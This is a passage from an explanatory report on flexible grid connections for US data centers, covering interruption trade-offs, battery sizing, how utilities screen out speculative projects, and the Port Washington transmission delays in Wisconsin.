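A flexible connection can let a developer avoid some of the wait without building a full power plant. Grids are usually short of power for only a small part of the year, during heat waves and cold spells, so a utility may be able to serve a new data center the rest of the year with its existing equipment. Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect supply for those hours of shortage to sell at a premium (*Navigating US data center energy demand*). A data center that uses less power in those hours provides much the same benefit as extra supply.

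In a hypothetical case, a 300 MW data center would have to wait until 2031 for a new line. The existing line can always supply 200 MW and supply the full 300 MW in all but 100 hours of the year. The utility offers to connect the site in 2029 if the data center cuts its demand by 100 MW during those hours.

100 MW × 100 hours = 10,000 MWh a year

If the data center otherwise ran at full power, it would lose about 0.4% of its yearly energy but open two years earlier. Few developers would refuse that trade on those figures alone.

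The pattern of interruptions matters as much as the total hours. If they come as 25 four-hour afternoons, a 400 MWh battery could cover each one without slowing the computers. If all 100 hours come in one winter storm, the battery would be empty after the first four, and the owner would have to run generators or pause a third of its computing. A company training a model may be able to pause, but one that answers users' questions can do so only if it has spare capacity at another site. A contract therefore needs to limit the length and frequency of interruptions and state how much notice the customer gets.

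By June 2026, utilities and developers had begun to negotiate agreements of this kind but were still looking for common operating guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026). BloombergNEF concluded in November that most policies for speeding up connections, including flexible ones, were too new for anyone to evaluate how long data centers wait under them. The hours of interruption and years saved are therefore still mostly promises.

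A flexible offer, which gives a project power earlier if it accepts interruptions, may also help a utility judge which projects are serious, but only if accepting it means giving something up. A land speculator would accept any number of hours of interruption, because it has no building to interrupt and an earlier power date makes the land easier to sell. A real developer has to ask its tenant first and may refuse, so a utility that looks only at whether applicants accept could even favor the speculator.

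The utility learns more if it asks how the customer will cut its use. To answer, the customer needs a design for batteries or generators, an air permit if the generators burn fuel, and a tenant that has agreed to slow down certain work. The utility can ask for an equipment order, or for a deposit that it keeps if the site fails a test. A speculator is unlikely to buy 400 MWh of batteries for an empty site. But these conditions also increase what a small developer has to finance, which brings back part of the problem that flexible connections could solve.

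### When a serious project still has to wait

Screening can shorten a queue without adding power to the grid. If five developers each want 400 MW and the area has room for 500 MW, deposit requirements might lead three to withdraw. The remaining two may both have land, tenants and loans, but one of them still can't connect until the utility adds capacity.

Wilden (2026) reported in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America analysts expect data center demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. BloombergNEF found little evidence that strict maturity requirements lead to faster connections. It considers the evidence for financial commitments stronger, but its main example is that AEP Ohio's pipeline shrank, and the developers that stayed still got connection dates of 2031 or later.

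Port Washington has the same problem. Oracle's collateral dispute ended in August, but the campus also needs a $1.4 billion transmission project. On 6 August, the Wisconsin commission revoked its finding that the project's application was complete (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). The American Transmission Company, which wants to build the project, had to restart a six-month process, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026).

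*ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (Kiefer, 2026) reported that the transmission company had filed a revised application by mid-September, after repeated changes to the project. If the six months began then, a decision would come around March 2027. We Energies is supposed to meet the campus's power needs by late 2027, so the transmission company would have well under a year to build.
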